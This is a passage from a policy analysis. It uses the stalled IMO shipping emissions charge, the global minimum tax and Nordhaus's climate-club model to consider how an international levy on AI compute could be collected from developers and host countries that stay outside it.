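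The principle also covers a member that rejects an amendment, because MARPOL treats that country as a non-member for that amendment. If the United States rejected the charge and the Netherlands accepted it, an American ship would still face it in Rotterdam. Only a ship that used only ports in countries outside the scheme could avoid the charge. Few large cargo ships could do that if the EU and China both took part.

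The charge would also be based on all the fuel the ship uses in a year, including on voyages between two ports that don't apply the rules. An AI levy on the same basis would charge Alder, the developer that moves a training run abroad, for the whole run, not only the share that corresponds to its sales in participating states.

A port can enforce a charge on a ship more easily than a tax office can enforce one on an AI model, because the ship must dock to earn money and is worth many times the charge.

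### The vote in October 2025

Port enforcement meant that the United States could not protect its shipping or the price of its imports by staying out, so it had to stop other countries from adopting the rules. Before the October meeting, it threatened countries that backed the charge with tariffs, port taxes, sanctions and visa restrictions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The day before the vote, Trump wrote that the United States would not adhere to this "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" in any form.

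Supporters began to fear that they could not win convincingly enough for the decision to stand. The IMO usually works by consensus, and states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing. Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries, was among the opponents, along with Russia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. China, Brazil, Britain and the EU were in favour, but Greece, Cyprus and Malta threatened to break with the rest of the EU.

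On 17 October the members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Singapore had proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia forced the vote on it. Six months earlier 63 states had supported the draft, so the threats probably changed some minds. They can't explain the whole result, because it is easier to vote to delay a draft than to reject it, and some shipowners had their own objections. Greek owners who had invested heavily in ships that run on liquefied natural gas sided with the opponents, according to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* (2026).

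### The return of the plan in 2026

The talks resumed in London at the end of April 2026. Nearly 100 delegations spoke, and the committee scheduled two rounds of negotiation for the autumn, with a possible vote on 4 December, according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026).

By September the mood had improved, but positions had changed little. Observers thought at least two-thirds of the states supported a central system for collecting the charge and rewarding early adopters, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). A Chinese proposal that included reward payments reportedly won broad support. Japan suggested that shipowners direct the money themselves instead of paying a set price, but others firmly rejected the idea. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers still opposed the charge,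 and the fund remained a main target even after its supporters offered to change and rename it.

Five more days of talks in November failed, and the vote planned for 4 December did not take place. Adoption now cannot happen before October 2027. Members may instead choose a weaker version with a slower start and less money for vulnerable countries, but they would have to approve that text in April. If they adopt either version in 2027, the rules could take effect in 2029, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said the country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

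The EU already charges for shipping emissions through its emissions trading system and sets its own fuel standard. Ship & Bunker expects other regions to follow if the global plan remains stalled.

The minimum tax has survived American opposition better than the shipping charge, partly because of how countries adopt it. Each parliament passes its own law, so more than 60 countries could go ahead without Washington. The shipping rules need a collective decision, so the United States could focus its opposition on a single meeting. Another reason is that minimum tax revenue goes to national treasuries, while the shipping charge would give an international agency billions of dollars to distribute, which Washington particularly objects to. An AI levy that paid for international oversight would be open to the same objection, though it would need far less money.

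### Nordhaus's climate club

Both charges try to collect what outsiders would otherwise avoid paying. The economist William Nordhaus proposed to penalise outsiders until joining became the cheaper choice. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts from the reason countries stay out of climate agreements. A country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but gets only a small part of the benefit. In a simple version of the model, a government that considers only its own interest sets a carbon price of:

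national carbon price = country's share of world output × global damage per tonne

If a tonne of CO2 does $25 of damage, a country that produces 10% of world output and acts alone will choose a carbon price of $2.50. Two countries can do better by acting together, but larger agreements are harder to sustain because the agreed price is further from what each member would choose alone. In this simple model, only groups of two or three are stable. Nordhaus also ran a more detailed model that started with the countries that had binding targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and included no penalties for leaving. The coalition collapsed in every run.

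In a climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same small tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus preferred this to charging for the carbon in each imported product, as CBAM does, because such a charge misses whatever a country doesn't export. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, for example, so a border charge would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

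Nordhaus worked out what the United States would gain or lose if all the other rich countries had joined a club with a carbon price of $25:

| Tariff on non-members | United States stays out | United States joins |
|---|---|---|
| None | gains $7.0 billion a year | loses $1.2 billion a year |
| 4% | loses $8.6 billion a year | gains $35.5 billion a year |

Without a tariff, the United States is better off staying out by $8.2 billion a year, but with one it is better off joining by $44.1 billion. Much of the difference comes from the tariffs it would collect as a member, which are worth $36.7 billion, compared with $15.6 billion for the tariffs it would avoid paying. The gain from collecting tariffs shrinks as more countries join, because fewer are left to tax.

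The full model divides the world into 15 regions and tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2 or 3% brought in nearly every region, and at $50 it took about 5%. At $100 even a 10% tariff left some regions outside, because the higher carbon price raised the cost of joining without raising the penalty for staying out. Canada joined in 88% of the cases with a tariff, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and India in 53%.

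### Retaliation

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because the treaty would change trade law to forbid it. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, dropped that assumption and let outsiders retaliate with the tariffs that suited them best. They also compared the club with carbon border taxes that each government sets in its own interest.

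The border taxes delivered only 3.4% of the extra cut in emissions that full cooperation would bring. They miss goods that aren't traded internationally, and they lower world fuel prices, which encourages more burning elsewhere. They also tax a foreign factory based on its industry's average emissions, so it gains nothing by becoming cleaner. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour note that this last problem may not apply to CBAM, which accepts data from individual plants.

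The club did much better, even with retaliation. The result depended on who founded it:

| Founding members | Highest carbon price at which every country joins | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

Full cooperation would cut emissions by 41%. The order in which countries join follows trade. When the EU and the United States are the founders, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey join early, and India and Australia join last.

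I find the first row hard to believe after 2025, because it implies that the EU could bring the United States into a climate agreement with tariffs alone. Outsiders in the model retaliate only against a club that already exists, and only with the tariffs that serve their own economies best. The United States made its threats before there was an agreement to join, and they included visa restrictions and sanctions. A small country deciding how to vote on the shipping charge faced an American penalty for supporting it and none for opposing it, the reverse of Nordhaus's design.

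An AI levy would suit a club better than a carbon price in one respect, because joining would cost so little. In the earlier estimate, a 0.1% levy on all of Malaysia's data centres came to about $34 million a year. If a country sold $20 billion of goods a year to the participating states, a 0.2% tariff would cost more than that, at $40 million. But the tariff would tax unrelated goods, such as rubber gloves and furniture, to enforce a small levy on computing, and WTO rules would have to change to allow it. Nordhaus thought climate change serious enough to justify this, but warned that the method "should not be used for every worthy initiative".

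### A backstop for an AI levy

Participating states could instead copy the minimum tax's order of collection. The country where the chips are located would have first claim to the levy, followed by the country of the developer's parent company, and then any other participating state where the developer has a subsidiary.

A parent-country rule would close the gap left by a border charge, which collected only $6 million of the $20 million levy once Alder had moved its training run. Under the rule, Alder's home state collects the whole $20 million, so moving the run saves Alder nothing. Alder could also move its parent company, but that is a much bigger step than renting chips abroad, and the states where its subsidiaries remained could still collect.

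A small haven would then do better to charge the levy itself. It could gain $20 million from Alder's run, whereas under a border charge it could claim only the $6 million due there. But an oversight levy is supposed to pay for inspectors, not enrich the haven's treasury. The participating states could let a haven keep part of what it collects, just as EU members keep a quarter of the customs duties they collect for the EU.

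The backstop is weaker against Birch, the developer that was never based in the participating states. If Birch has customers there but no subsidiary, the states have no local company to bill and would need a charge on its sales. Birch's home country also matters much more than Alder's haven, because it could do what the United States did over the minimum tax.

### The United States, China and the UAE outside a levy

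**The United States** would be the non-participant with the power to negotiate an exemption. Its companies own most of the world's AI compute. Because the parent-country rule would not apply to them, participating states would depend on the backstop for most of the compute outside their own territory. They would collect it from the companies' subsidiaries, and the US government has already threatened to tax foreign investors to stop the same kind of rule.

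A compromise might resemble the side-by-side package. If Congress passed its own AI tax, such as the one in Rep. Greg Casar's bill, the participating states could accept it in place of the levy. This would do little to weaken efforts against leakage, because a developer in Texas would pay more under a 2% American tax than under a 0.1% levy. But it would sharply reduce the oversight budget. A 0.1% levy on the world's largest AI sites was estimated earlier to raise nearly $500 million a year. If the five largest American owners' share of those sites matched their 71% share of all compute, exempting them would leave about $145 million. The participating states could ask for a fixed American contribution in return, although Washington has resisted paying into an international fund for shipping.

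Even with an exemption, American groups could still owe the levy on data centres inside participating states, just as they still pay domestic top-up taxes. Charges on sales to local customers would be harder to defend, judging by the tariff threats over digital services taxes.

**China** has not habitually opposed international charges. It joined the 2021 minimum tax agreement, though it appears not to have enacted the tax, and it backed the shipping framework before the 2025 vote. It could stay out of an AI levy without having to negotiate. Its developers can train at home, and those that publish their models may have few foreign sales or offices for a backstop to charge. ByteDance and Alibaba are more exposed because they have large foreign businesses. The clusters that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and Thailand would also fall under the first claim if those countries joined.

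The UAE looks like the kind of small haven a backstop is designed for. It opposed the shipping charge, but it adopted the top-up tax once other countries could collect the money instead. It also depends on American chips. If other countries could likewise collect an AI levy that it chose not to charge, it would have good reason to collect the money itself.

A host country's incentive to charge the levy itself depends on a credible threat that another country will otherwise collect it. If the United States joined the levy, it could charge OpenAI for the compute it used at Stargate UAE, and the Emirati government would lose revenue by charging nothing. If the United States stayed out and won an exemption for its companies, the UAE could host their training without a levy, with little risk that another country would collect one.
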